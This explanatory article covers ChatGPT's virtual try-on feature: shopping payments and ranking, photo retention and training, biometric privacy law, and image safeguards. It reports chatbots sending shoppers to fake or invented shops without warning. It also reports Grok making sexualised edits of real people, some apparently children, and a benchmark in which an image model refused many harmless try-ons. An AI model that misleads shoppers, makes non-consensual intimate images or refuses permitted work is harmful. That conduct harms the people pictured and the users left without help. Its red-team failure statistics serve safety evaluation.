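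ChatGPT's first well-publicised try-on tool came from a merchant, the cosmetics company L'Oréal, which announced in June 2026 that shoppers would be able to try on make-up from its Maybelline brand in ChatGPT. The tool uses L'Oréal's own augmented reality software, ModiFace, and shows the make-up "in real time", according to *ChatGPT Is Getting a Maybelline Makeup Try-On Tool From L’Oréal* (Ticong, 2026).

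L'Oréal supplies the software for its make-up try-on and shows its own products, while OpenAI's Try on button uses OpenAI's image model and works on listings from many merchants. Make-up is also easier to simulate in one respect, because lipstick changes the colour of a small area and doesn't hang or fold as clothing does.

In November, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet. It works with dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can browse websites and buy things for the user. The user saves a card once. Before each purchase, the user checks the shop, the items and the total, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number, so neither the shop nor the dot gets the real one.

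Someone could use the Try on button to choose a coat and then ask their dot to buy it. Few people can do this yet, because the rollout covers only adult Pro subscribers in the United States with an eligible US card. Some websites also don't accept purchases by agents, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes.

### How a product gets a Try on button

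ChatGPT needs information about a coat before the coat can appear in a listing with a Try on button. Merchants can apply to send this information directly in a product feed, a regularly updated file of their products with details such as prices and descriptions. ACP, which OpenAI originally used for purchases, now also carries these feeds and details of promotions. Merchants can also send them through other companies' systems, such as Stripe's and Salesforce's.

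By March 2026, Target, Sephora, Nordstrom and several other large US retailers had connected to ACP in this way. Shopify merchants don't have to do anything, because Shopify Catalog already passes their product information to ChatGPT. ChatGPT also uses information from other providers, so it may show a coat whose seller has never dealt with OpenAI.

ChatGPT then selects which products to show. It gives price more weight if the shopper sets a budget, for example by asking for a waterproof coat under $150. It also draws on answers its language model produced before seeing any new search results, so what the model learned in training can influence which coats appear. OpenAI's product policies and safety standards rule out some items, and the company warns that ChatGPT won't show every suitable product.

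If several merchants sell the chosen coat, ChatGPT ranks them. OpenAI names some of the factors, such as price and whether the merchant makes the item, but doesn't say how much each one counts. If the manufacturer charges $140 and another shop charges $125, the published rules aren't enough to predict which will rank first, though the cheaper offer may have a "Best price" label. OpenAI expects to tailor these rankings more closely to each user's preferences.

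The try-on button seems to come automatically with a merchant's listing. OpenAI does not mention a separate application or fee for it, or a way to remove it.

### How OpenAI earns money from shopping

OpenAI says product results are not advertisements, so a coat company can't pay to put its coat, with its Try on button, at the top of the results.

Instant Checkout gave OpenAI a direct way to earn money from sales. OpenAI planned to charge merchants 4% of each purchase, according to Spree Commerce's *OpenAI Just Blinked*. Spree Commerce sells software for online shops, so it benefits when merchants keep their own checkouts. Better evidence for the 4% figure is hard to find.

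The fee would have been less of a problem for merchants than the lost sales. Suppose 9 out of 300 shoppers would buy a $100 coat on the shop's website. If only a third as many buy it in ChatGPT, the shop makes 3 sales instead of 9 and takes in $600 less. A 4% fee on those 3 sales would be $12.

Most people now pay on merchants' websites, and it is unclear whether OpenAI earns anything from those purchases. Neither its shopping instructions nor its announcement of Wallet mentions commissions. The April 2025 promise that affiliate deals would not influence the results covers only ranking, so OpenAI could keep it and still earn commissions.

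Advertising is OpenAI's clearest source of income connected with shopping. Ticong reports that three L'Oréal brands, SkinCeuticals, CeraVe and Garnier, joined a trial of advertisements in ChatGPT. Shopping features may also increase subscription income, since Wallet is so far available only on the Pro plan. OpenAI does not seem to have published how much it earns from shopping, including from people who use try-on.

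OpenAI pays for each try-on picture it generates, even when the user has a free account and buys nothing. At the prices it charges developers, a picture costs roughly 0.6 to 10 cents, so 20 try-ons would cost between 12 cents and $2. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

OpenAI presumably expects to benefit from try-on, plausibly in several ways. People who plan their purchases in ChatGPT have more reason to come back, especially once they have saved a reference photo and a folder of clothes. More shopping conversations would also make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers and give merchants more reason to send their product feeds. If OpenAI later charges for purchases again, it will already have people shopping in ChatGPT. These are inferences from what the company has done, and OpenAI has not stated any of them as its motive.

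Competition is another likely reason. Google had offered a similar tool for more than a year, and Oberoi said OpenAI was borrowing directly from Google Shopping.

### Fake shops in ChatGPT's answers

ChatGPT sometimes sends shoppers to fake shops. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, ran the largest test of this problem. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. It asked for online shops, alternative sellers and the brands' regional websites.

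Podqi collected 6,795 answers and found risky websites in about 9% of them, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

Across all three, 57% of the answers with a risky website recommended it as a place to shop, and another 34% included it without a warning. ChatGPT warned people most often, in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. About 6% of all its answers still included a risky site without a warning.

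Shoppers were more likely to encounter these sites when they asked about international delivery or a brand's local website. The rate for those questions was 16% across the three chatbots. Sometimes a chatbot invented a regional shop that the brand didn't have. The rate was also higher for smaller brands than for well-known ones.

Podqi studied answers to questions about where to shop, so its figures don't mean that 8% of the listings with a Try on button lead to fake shops. It did not measure how many people visited the sites or lost money. Its definition of a risky site was broad, covering sellers of suspected counterfeits as well as abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a criminal takes them over. Podqi's business also gives it a reason to draw attention to the problem.

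The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round of questions to 7% in the second. Both rounds took place in the same month, so it is too early to call this a lasting improvement.

A narrower study by the security firm Netcraft found a lower rate. Netcraft asked four chatbots, including ChatGPT, how to log in to the websites of large banks and retailers. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of the answers. The study counted only sites that attackers controlled, which probably explains part of the difference.

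Some people have lost money shopping through ChatGPT. In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, journalist Amanda Caswell describes ordering a swimsuit and shorts from what looked like a popular brand's official website. The branding and photos matched, the text was professional, and the discount was a believable 50%. The order never arrived, and the real company had no record of it.

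In reply, OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in its shopping results. It said it had acted against those it had identified and was improving its safeguards. After Podqi's study, OpenAI and Google said they were still working on accuracy and protection from deceptive sites. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own measurement of the problem.

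Try-on could make a fake shop more persuasive. These shops often copy photos from the real brand, and an image model can make a try-on just as well from a stolen photo. A shopper who has just seen themselves in the swimsuit may be less likely to check the seller. Caswell now compares the shop's web address with the brand's official one and looks for mentions of the shop outside ChatGPT. These checks take a few minutes and don't depend on the chatbot being right.

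### Google's try-on tool

Google is OpenAI's closest rival in try-on, because it also shows products from many shops and lets people use their own photos. It launched this version of its tool in the United States in July 2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). On 8 October, Google added shoes and announced an expansion to Australia, Canada and Japan (*Our try on tool adds shoes and will expand to new countries*, 2025). It said the tool worked with "billions" of clothing items.

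Google has continued to bring its try-on tool to more countries. It began releasing it in Malaysia in June 2026, according to Google's *You can now virtually try on clothes and shoes* (2026). The Philippines followed in July, according to Interaksyon's *Google rolls out virtual clothing ‘Try On feature in the Philippines* (2026).

The tool originally needed a full-body photo. Google gives more detailed instructions than OpenAI. It asks users to stand up, wear fitted clothes and have someone or something hold the camera at a moderate distance. Baggy clothes can distort the result. Users may not upload photos of children.

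Since December 2025, US shoppers have also been able to give Google a selfie and their usual clothing size, which the image model Nano Banana uses to generate several full-body pictures of them. The shopper picks one to use for future try-ons. Google's *Generate a digital version of yourself to virtually try on clothes* identifies the model at launch as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google's help page still calls it Nano Banana. Google has not made clear whether a newer version has replaced it or which model puts the clothes on the shopper.

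A selfie and a clothing size give only a rough idea of someone's body shape, because two people who both wear a medium may have quite different shoulders and hips. Google says selecting a size can improve the accuracy of the body shape, a more modest claim than saying the clothes will fit. ChatGPT avoids part of this problem when it has a full-body photo, as it did in Oberoi's test.

| | ChatGPT | Google |
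|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2026 | July 2025 in the United States |
| Photo | Selfie, with a request for a full-body photo in Oberoi's test | Full-body photo, or a selfie in the United States |
| Clothing size | Not requested | Requested with a selfie, to help generate the body |
| Products | Clothes and accessories | Tops, bottoms, dresses and shoes |
| Countries | No published list | Include the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Malaysia and the Philippines |
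| Image model | ChatGPT Images | Nano Banana for generating a body from a selfie |

ChatGPT's main advantage is that shoppers can search for clothes and try them on in the same conversation. Google has longer experience with try-on and is clearer about where its tool works. Google also explicitly includes shoes, whereas OpenAI explicitly includes only accessories, so someone who wants to try on boots in ChatGPT will have to check whether the try-on button appears.

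The companies also handle payment differently. On the day OpenAI announced it was moving away from Instant Checkout, the clothing retailer Gap said shoppers would be able to buy its products directly in Gemini. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) describes this as an early test of whether people are willing to buy in a chatbot. If they are, Google may be able to earn money at every step from the first search to the sale.

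### Tools that shops run themselves

Other companies offer try-on in their own shops. The largest well-documented example is the tool in Alibaba's Taobao shopping app. Shoppers can see the try-on picture and buy the item in the same app, so Alibaba can check whether people buy what they try on.

Google's shopping service competes with retailers' own try-on tools, but Google also helps retailers build them, as Google Cloud did for Breuninger. OpenAI is in a similar position because retailers can pay to use its image models in their own tools.

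Zalando's sizing tool uses photos of the customer to help them choose a size, a problem ChatGPT's pictures don't solve. Someone who already likes a pair of trousers but doesn't know which size to order would get more help from it than from a picture made by ChatGPT or Google.

### What merchants gain and what they give up

ChatGPT can introduce merchants to people already looking for something to buy. Etsy sold little through Instant Checkout, but its spokesperson said ChatGPT's recommendations were bringing visitors to its website. The travel company Expedia reported fast-growing traffic from AI search and said a high share of those visitors booked. Neither company gave figures. The grocery delivery company Instacart said only a very small percentage of its orders started with AI agents.

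The Try on button also gives clothing merchants a feature that would be expensive to build. A small Shopify shop seems to need only a decent product picture and a place in ChatGPT's listings, rather than an image model, a photo studio or its own app.

In exchange, merchants lose some control over how people see their products. ChatGPT may rewrite a coat's title and description, add a label and place the coat beside a competitor's. It then generates a picture of the coat on a customer, and OpenAI doesn't describe any way for the merchant to check the picture first. If the picture shows the wrong buttons, the customer may complain to the shop, even though ChatGPT made the mistake.

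In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Business Hub, where business owners who verify their identity can connect a product feed and see how often ChatGPT mentions their business and how many people click through to its website. OpenAI's description doesn't mention figures for try-ons, so a merchant may not be able to tell whether people who tried on its coat were more likely to visit its website.

The end of Instant Checkout gave merchants back an important part of the sale, because a shopper who pays on the merchant's own website can join its loyalty scheme, use a coupon and add other products to the basket. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that retailers want the chance to show customers their other products, and that without it they become suppliers of a commodity.

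Large retailers can regain more control by building apps, as Walmart has done with its chatbot, Sparky, which it planned to run in both ChatGPT and Gemini. A small shop is less likely to have the money or staff for that. It can suggest matching boots to a customer who tries on a coat on its own site, but in ChatGPT the customer may next try on a cheaper coat from another seller.

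## What happens to the photographs people upload?

OpenAI keeps a shopper's reference photo until the shopper deletes it. Under its general policies, the company removes deleted data from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions, and may use uploaded pictures to train its models unless the user turns off a setting. Those policies contain very little about try-on, and OpenAI's try-on instructions don't cover deletion times, training or whether merchants receive the photo.

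### Where ChatGPT keeps the pictures

One try-on can leave pictures in several places.

| Picture | Where ChatGPT keeps it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference photo | Settings, Personalization, Reference photos | Select the photo, then the delete icon |
| Photo uploaded in an ordinary conversation | The conversation, and the Library or Space | Delete both the conversation and the saved file |
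| Finished try-on picture | The conversation and Images | Delete the conversation |

Deleting a conversation does not delete a file saved separately in the Library, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*. A shopper who uploads a full-body photo and later deletes the chat may therefore still have the photo in their account. On some accounts, a photo deleted from the Library first moves to a "Recently deleted" folder, where the user can restore it or choose "Delete forever".

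OpenAI has not said whether photos added through the Try on button are also saved to the Library. The Library automatically saves files that people upload in chats, and the button appears in a chat, so users looking for a photo may want to check both places.

People may be able to delete a finished picture from ChatGPT's Library without deleting the whole conversation. TechRadar's *I couldn’t figure out how to delete old ChatGPT images* reports that the Library has a delete option for pictures created since its redesign in May 2026, but not for older ones. Try-on began in October, so its pictures should have the option. Deleting the reference photo probably doesn't delete the pictures ChatGPT has already made from it, since ChatGPT stores them separately.

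People who share a device can also hide a conversation. On 20 October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which open with a four-digit PIN or the device's security check. Files from a locked chat don't appear in the Library. Locking a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether the company may use it for training.

### How long deleted photos remain

According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company removes personal data from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting it. The policy counts uploaded images as personal data, so the 30-day limit should cover reference photos. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same period for conversations and saved files but doesn't mention reference photos.

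OpenAI also doesn't say what happens to the old photo when a user selects "Change photo". It may treat the replacement as a deletion, but a user who wants to be sure can delete the old photo before adding the new one.

The company can keep data longer for security or legal reasons. For example, it may keep content that led it to ban an account. Courts can also order it to keep data, as one did in 2025 in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI said it was challenging the newspaper's demand but had to comply in the meantime.

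Another exception covers data that OpenAI has already "de-identified" and separated from the user's account for training. Removing names and addresses may be enough to hide who wrote a piece of text, but a clear photo of a face can identify someone without a name attached. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but it doesn't explain whether it blurs faces, leaves such photos out or does something else.

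### Training on uploaded photos

OpenAI says it may use images from consumer accounts to train its models. The setting that controls this, "Improve the model for everyone", is under Settings > Data controls. It is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. For Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts, training is off by default.

Users can turn the setting off without losing their saved chats, but the change applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats a reference photo that someone uploaded before turning off training and then uses in a new conversation, so it is safest to turn off training before uploading one. Deleting a photo later would not reverse any training that had already used it.

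If a user selects thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. A shopper who gives a thumbs down because a coat has the wrong buttons might make their photo available for training. They could avoid this by describing the mistake in the chat and asking for a new picture.

Temporary Chat offers more privacy because ChatGPT doesn't save files from these chats to the user's account and OpenAI doesn't train on them, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If the user later saves the chat, the normal rules apply. Someone could try uploading their photo and a picture of the item in a Temporary Chat instead of using the Try on button. OpenAI doesn't say whether the button works there or, if it does, whether ChatGPT still saves the reference photo.

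### Who else may see them

Some people at OpenAI and its contractors can see user content. The company says they may do so only to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. OpenAI says it logs all access and advises people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed.

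Merchants probably don't receive the photo. They have no technical need for it, because the listing supplies the picture of the item and OpenAI's model generates the try-on image. When OpenAI introduced shopping research in 2025, it said that users' chats were "never shared with retailers". It has not made the same promise about try-on. Its US privacy policy allows it to give personal data to "search and shopping providers" that work on its behalf, but doesn't specify what they receive.

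When a user shares information with a merchant's own app, the merchant's terms apply, so someone who uses L'Oréal's make-up tool in ChatGPT should read L'Oréal's privacy policy too.

OpenAI also says it doesn't sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. It chooses which advertisements to show people on the Free and Go plans, and can use their past chats to do so. For example, a conversation about winter coats could lead to coat advertisements. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses anything from the photos to choose advertisements.

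### What Illinois law covers

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is an unusually important law on this subject. It lets individuals sue companies, and such lawsuits "have exploded in recent years", according to Morrison Foerster's *Applying BIPA’s Health Care Exemption to Virtual Try-On Technologies*.

BIPA protects "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry". The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* excludes photographs from the definition, along with physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. A company that collects biometric identifiers must tell people, get their consent and publish a policy on how long it keeps the data before destroying it.

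A saved reference photo is not in itself a biometric identifier, but measurements that software takes from it might be. A lawsuit against Apple concerns such measurements, called "faceprints", which are sets of 128 numbers that the iPhone's Photos app calculates from faces in people's pictures. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple failed to end the case on 30 September. The judge held that faceprints stored in encrypted form in Apple's cloud still counted as Apple's under the law.

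A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against Samsung because the phone and tablet users who sued had not plausibly claimed that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. That defence would be harder for OpenAI, which stores users' content on its own systems and those of its service providers. But anyone suing OpenAI would still have to show that it held a scan of their face geometry as well as a photo.

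### Lawsuits over try-on tools

The best-known lawsuits over virtual try-on involve glasses and sunglasses. Christian Dior's tool used a shopper's webcam to show how sunglasses would look on them. Delma Warmack-Stillwell sued, claiming Dior had collected her biometric information without notice or consent and had no proper public policy for keeping and destroying it. National Law Review's *Illinois Federal Court Rules that BIPA Health Care Exemption Applies to Sunglasses* (2023) reports that a federal court dismissed the case on 10 February 2023.

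Judge Elaine Bucklo based the ruling on an exemption for "information captured from a patient in a health care setting". US regulators classify even non-prescription sunglasses as medical devices because they protect the eyes. According to *Dior's Virtual Try-On Tool Fits in BIPA Healthcare Exemption, Illinois Court Says* (Phillips, 2023), this classification made the shopper a "patient", whether she wanted the sunglasses for her health or for fashion. Another Illinois federal judge had applied the same exemption to a tool from Frames for America the previous September.

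That reasoning is now less secure. In the summer of 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, revived a similar case against an eyewear company. It ruled that the lower court had dismissed the case too early and needed more evidence about whether the exemption applied, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. Companies may now find it harder to use the exemption to end a case at the start, though it could still cover eyewear.

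Louis Vuitton faced a similar suit, filed in New York in April 2022, over a tool for glasses and sunglasses. The company argued that the Illinois law didn't apply to conduct outside the state and that another company ran the tool and collected the data. The court rejected both arguments, according to Duane Morris' *Dior Dismissed From Illinois BIPA Class Action Lawsuit Challenging Virtual Try-On Technology*. But the court dismissed the claim about a missing retention policy because the shoppers had not shown the kind of injury needed for standing in federal court.

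The rest of the case could continue, but the shoppers dropped it in April 2023. Louis Vuitton appeared to have settled, according to The Fashion Law's *Plaintiffs Drop BIPA Claims in Louis Vuitton Eyewear Try-On Case* (2023), so the court never decided whether the tool had broken the law.

In *MAC Cosmetics Virtual Try-On BIPA Class Action*, Levine (2026) reports that a judge has allowed a newer suit, over MAC's make-up try-on tool, to proceed. The shoppers allege, but have not yet proved, that MAC scanned their facial geometry without consent. MAC could not easily use Dior's defence, because lipstick does not protect vision. OpenAI would have the same difficulty if someone sued over trying on a coat, though it might try the defence for sunglasses.

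Less money is probably at stake than before. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can generally recover damages only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. Someone who tried on 20 coats would have one claim for damages instead of 20. In 2026, a federal appeals court applied the change to older cases, and experts expect this to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

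### Does a general image editor scan a face?

None of these rulings answers this question. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the judges in the Dior and Louis Vuitton cases didn't have to examine the software and decide whether it scanned faces. Dior won because of an exemption, and the Louis Vuitton case ended before a trial.

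The technology may also differ. A tool that shows sunglasses on live video has to keep locating the shopper's eyes and nose so that the glasses stay in place as the shopper moves. This is close to what scanning face geometry ordinarily means. A general image editor converts the whole photo, including the face, clothes and background, into numbers and uses them to generate a new picture. It may never separately measure the distance between the shopper's eyes.

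OpenAI could argue that such a model only processes a photograph, and the law excludes photographs. A shopper's lawyer could answer that the model's numbers must contain the shape of the face, because otherwise it couldn't draw the same face again. The law's definition doesn't require a scan to produce a list of distances.

Much may depend on whether a scan must be able to identify someone. Apple's faceprints help its software recognise the same person in different photos. A try-on model doesn't need to recognise anyone, because the shopper supplies the photo. If a court decided that any calculation capturing the shape of a face was a scan, the law could cover many ordinary photo editors, including ones that only remove red-eye. That is a good reason to expect a narrower reading, but a court could still choose the broader one.

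OpenAI has not explained how the Try on button makes its pictures. Even if the image model doesn't measure faces, a separate program might do so before or after the model runs, for example to check that the face hasn't changed. OpenAI's US privacy policy doesn't list biometric data among the information the company collects. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't think it collects any, but a court would look at what the software does.

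### European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any photo of an identifiable person that a company like OpenAI processes. OpenAI therefore needs a legal basis for using a reference photo even if the photo isn't biometric data. The UK has its own version of the GDPR with very similar rules.

The GDPR defines biometric data as data that comes from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. According to the regulation's introductory text, a photograph counts as biometric data only when a company processes it by technical means that make it possible to identify or authenticate a person.

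Suppose a shopper in Lyon uploads a selfie to try on a hat. If OpenAI only stores the selfie and draws the hat on it, the selfie is probably ordinary personal data. If OpenAI also created a faceprint to find the shopper in other people's photos, the faceprint would be biometric data, and stricter rules would usually require the shopper's explicit consent. The law allows a few other grounds, such as a substantial public interest set out in legislation, but they are unlikely to fit a shopping tool.

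Consent is one of several possible legal bases for processing ordinary personal data. According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI processes what users upload because this is necessary to fulfil its contract with them. That basis fits try-on well, since OpenAI can't show a shopper wearing an item without using their photo.

For training, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" instead. This basis doesn't require consent, but the user's interests must not outweigh the company's, and users have a right to object. In practice, they can refuse through the training setting. Neither the contract nor legitimate interests would be enough for OpenAI to use biometric data to identify someone, and the European policy doesn't mention biometric data.

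The GDPR is clearer about identification than the Illinois definition, so OpenAI probably has a stronger argument in Europe that an ordinary try-on doesn't involve biometric data, though this still depends on what its software does with the face. European users have a right to ask OpenAI for a copy of their personal data and for information about how the company processes it. A shopper could use this right to ask whether OpenAI has created a faceprint from their reference photo, and could complain to their national data protection authority if the company didn't answer properly.

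## What prevents harmful pictures of real people?

Software that can put a coat on a shopper can also change the clothes of a former partner, a colleague or a child in someone else's photo. The result could humiliate or sexualise someone who never agreed to it. In its system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI acknowledges that without safeguards, the model's greater realism could "allow more convincing deepfakes" (realistic fake pictures) of real people. OpenAI gave nearly the same warning about Images 2.0 in April.

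OpenAI forbids some uses and runs automatic checks on requests, uploaded photos and finished pictures. These checks can detect nudity far more easily than a lack of consent.

### Whose photo may a user upload?

OpenAI's shopping instructions describe try-on as a way to see how an item could look "on you". They include no rule about photos of other people, although Oberoi found that the button also accepts existing pictures from the phone's gallery.

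OpenAI's general *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, ban harassment, non-consensual intimate content, and using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". People who break the rules may lose access to OpenAI's services.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) contained an earlier, stricter rule that users could not edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The current usage policies don't repeat this rule, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still applies it.

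If someone uses their sister's photo to see whether a hat would suit her before buying it for her, the 2025 rule would require her explicit agreement. Under the 2026 wording, the need for her agreement depends on whether people could mistake the picture for a real photograph. With a good try-on they usually could, so it is safer to ask her first.

OpenAI's try-on instructions don't mention a consent declaration or a permission rule, though some other tools have had one or the other. OpenAI required people who uploaded photos of friends and family to Sora, a video generator it closed in April 2026, to attest that everyone pictured had consented. Google tells users of its try-on tool to upload a photo of themselves or one they have permission to use, with nobody else in it. A declaration wouldn't stop someone willing to lie, but well-meaning users would learn the rule from it.

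Google also rules out photos of children. OpenAI's instructions don't, so it's unclear whether a parent may use the feature to see a raincoat on their six-year-old. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit sexualising anyone under 18 and shaming a minor's body type or appearance, but those rules don't cover an ordinary try-on picture.

Neither the usage policies nor the try-on instructions mention swimwear or underwear. An adult may reasonably want to see how a swimsuit looks on them, but the same picture could be sexual harassment if someone else made it without their permission. OpenAI may block some of these try-ons, but shoppers can only find out by trying.

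### The checks, in order

When a user uploads a photo of a woman and a picture of a dress and asks ChatGPT to combine them, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies before it reaches the image model. If the user instead asks for a nude picture of the woman, ChatGPT should refuse at this point.

If the request passes, another program examines the text and both pictures. OpenAI calls this program a safety reasoning model and has trained it to consider what the user intends as well as what the pictures show. Intent matters for try-on because a request to combine a photo of a woman at work with a shop's photo of lingerie can be harmful even if each photo is harmless. If the program finds a violation, it stops the image model from making the picture.

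The same program then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This can catch problems that were not apparent from the request, such as a dress that comes out transparent.

People who press the Try on button don't type a request, so the first check has little text to review. The checks on the photos and the finished picture probably matter more for try-on than for most other uses of ChatGPT Images, though the system card does not discuss the button.

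Checks like these cannot establish consent. A woman trying on a swimsuit and a former partner using her photo without permission could upload the same two pictures. Software could compare the uploaded photo with a live selfie to see whether the user is the person pictured, but this use of face recognition could bring try-on under biometric privacy laws. It would also prevent the harmless surprise with the hat.

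OpenAI removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its training data so that its models are less likely to learn to produce it. It also checks uploads against known abuse images through hash matching, which compares the pictures' digital fingerprints. To look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued, it uses a classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) from the child-safety organisation Thorn. OpenAI reports confirmed material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The company says it has seen users try to make its models produce CSAM.

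On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own detection tool, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The tool's model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers its training data, test results, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call publishing this information a rare move. To find new abuse images, platforms had relied on a few classifiers whose makers published very little about how well they worked.

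### How often do forbidden pictures get through?

OpenAI tested its safeguards with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. It ran the same prompts through both versions of Images 2.5 and through Images 2.0. In some cases the model produced a harmless picture, and in others the checks blocked the request. The table shows how often a forbidden picture got past all the checks, for all prompts and for the categories most relevant to try-on.

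| Type of prompt | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Other, including compromising pictures of real people | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

For sexual prompts, Sunburst appears to have failed about a quarter as often as Images 2.0, a difference of perhaps three prompts. The reported percentages match 1, 2 and 4 failures out of 193 prompts. OpenAI doesn't publish the counts, but 193 also fits the other percentages it gives for this category.

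OpenAI compared the models using McNemar's test, which suits systems that receive the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which one model failed and the other succeeded. If the models were equally safe, each of these failures would be equally likely to come from either model.

Suppose Sunburst's single failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed. That leaves three prompts, and Images 2.0 failed all of them. The chance of three coin tosses all landing the same way is:

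p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

If Sunburst's failure was on a different prompt, the split is four to one, and p is 0.375. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and neither result is close. Even if Sunburst had made no mistakes, p would have been 0.125, because the older model failed too few times for the test to show a significant improvement.

Sunburst's true failure rate on prompts like these is also uncertain, since one failure in 193 gives a standard 95% confidence interval of almost zero to nearly 3%. The differences in the other categories are not statistically significant either.

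Across all prompts, Sunburst produced a harmless picture 77% of the time, and the checks blocked 21.9%. For sexual prompts, those figures were 10.4% and 89.1%. Protection against sexual pictures therefore depends heavily on blocking, but OpenAI doesn't report how much each stage contributed.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden picture. The system card doesn't give the share of real requests that resemble the test prompts. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's announcement of Images 2.6. If 1 request in 100,000 resembled the test prompts, a number made up for this example, there would be 40,000 such requests a week, and a failure rate of 1.09% would let through about 440 forbidden pictures.

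OpenAI also warns that its automatic labelling may contain errors and that the results apply only to this set of prompts and this version of the safeguards. The card has no separate results for try-on. It also doesn't say how many of the sexual prompts included a photo of a real person. Those prompts would be the closest match to misuse of the Try on button. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the newer Images 2.6, so the figures above may not describe the pictures ChatGPT makes now.

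### Blocking harmless requests

All the prompts in OpenAI's test were meant to break the rules, so a system that refused every request would have got a perfect score. The results therefore do not measure how often the checks block harmless requests, such as one to see how a coat would look.

In Alibaba's try-on benchmark, GPT Image 2 returned no picture for about 14% of cases. If platform restrictions were the reason, many of those refusals were probably mistakes. ChatGPT's own checks may be stricter or looser.

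Mistaken refusals are hard to avoid when abuse is rare. Suppose people request 100,000 swimwear try-ons, of which 1,000 are abusive. If the checks stop 99% of the abusive requests and 5% of the harmless ones, they block 990 abusive requests and 4,950 harmless ones, so five out of six refusals are mistaken.

OpenAI has chosen to refuse fewer requests than before. In 2025, Joanne, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Joanne expected the company to keep changing its policies in response to feedback. The system card describes a similar change in testing, which now puts more weight on the risk of a harmful result and less on whether a request matches a forbidden category.

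This approach is sensible for swimwear, because banning the whole category would turn away people shopping for a holiday. But whether a swimwear picture is harmful often depends on consent, which the software can't detect. Users who think OpenAI has enforced a rule wrongly can appeal.

### What happened with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos that other people had posted. Many asked it to show women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and some of the photos were of children. Grok posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

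Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. By then, X had said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

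A try-on in ChatGPT is less public. The user has to supply the photo, and the picture appears in a private conversation instead of under the victim's own post. A harmful picture is therefore less likely to spread within minutes, although the user can still save it and post it elsewhere.

OpenAI would also find X's solution harder to adopt, because asking to see yourself in a bikini is normal with a shopping tool, while few people need that from a chatbot on a social network.

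### Marks that identify AI-made pictures

OpenAI marks pictures from Images 2.5 in two ways to show where they came from. It attaches C2PA metadata, a signed record of the picture's origin, to the file. The picture itself also contains SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind that software can detect.

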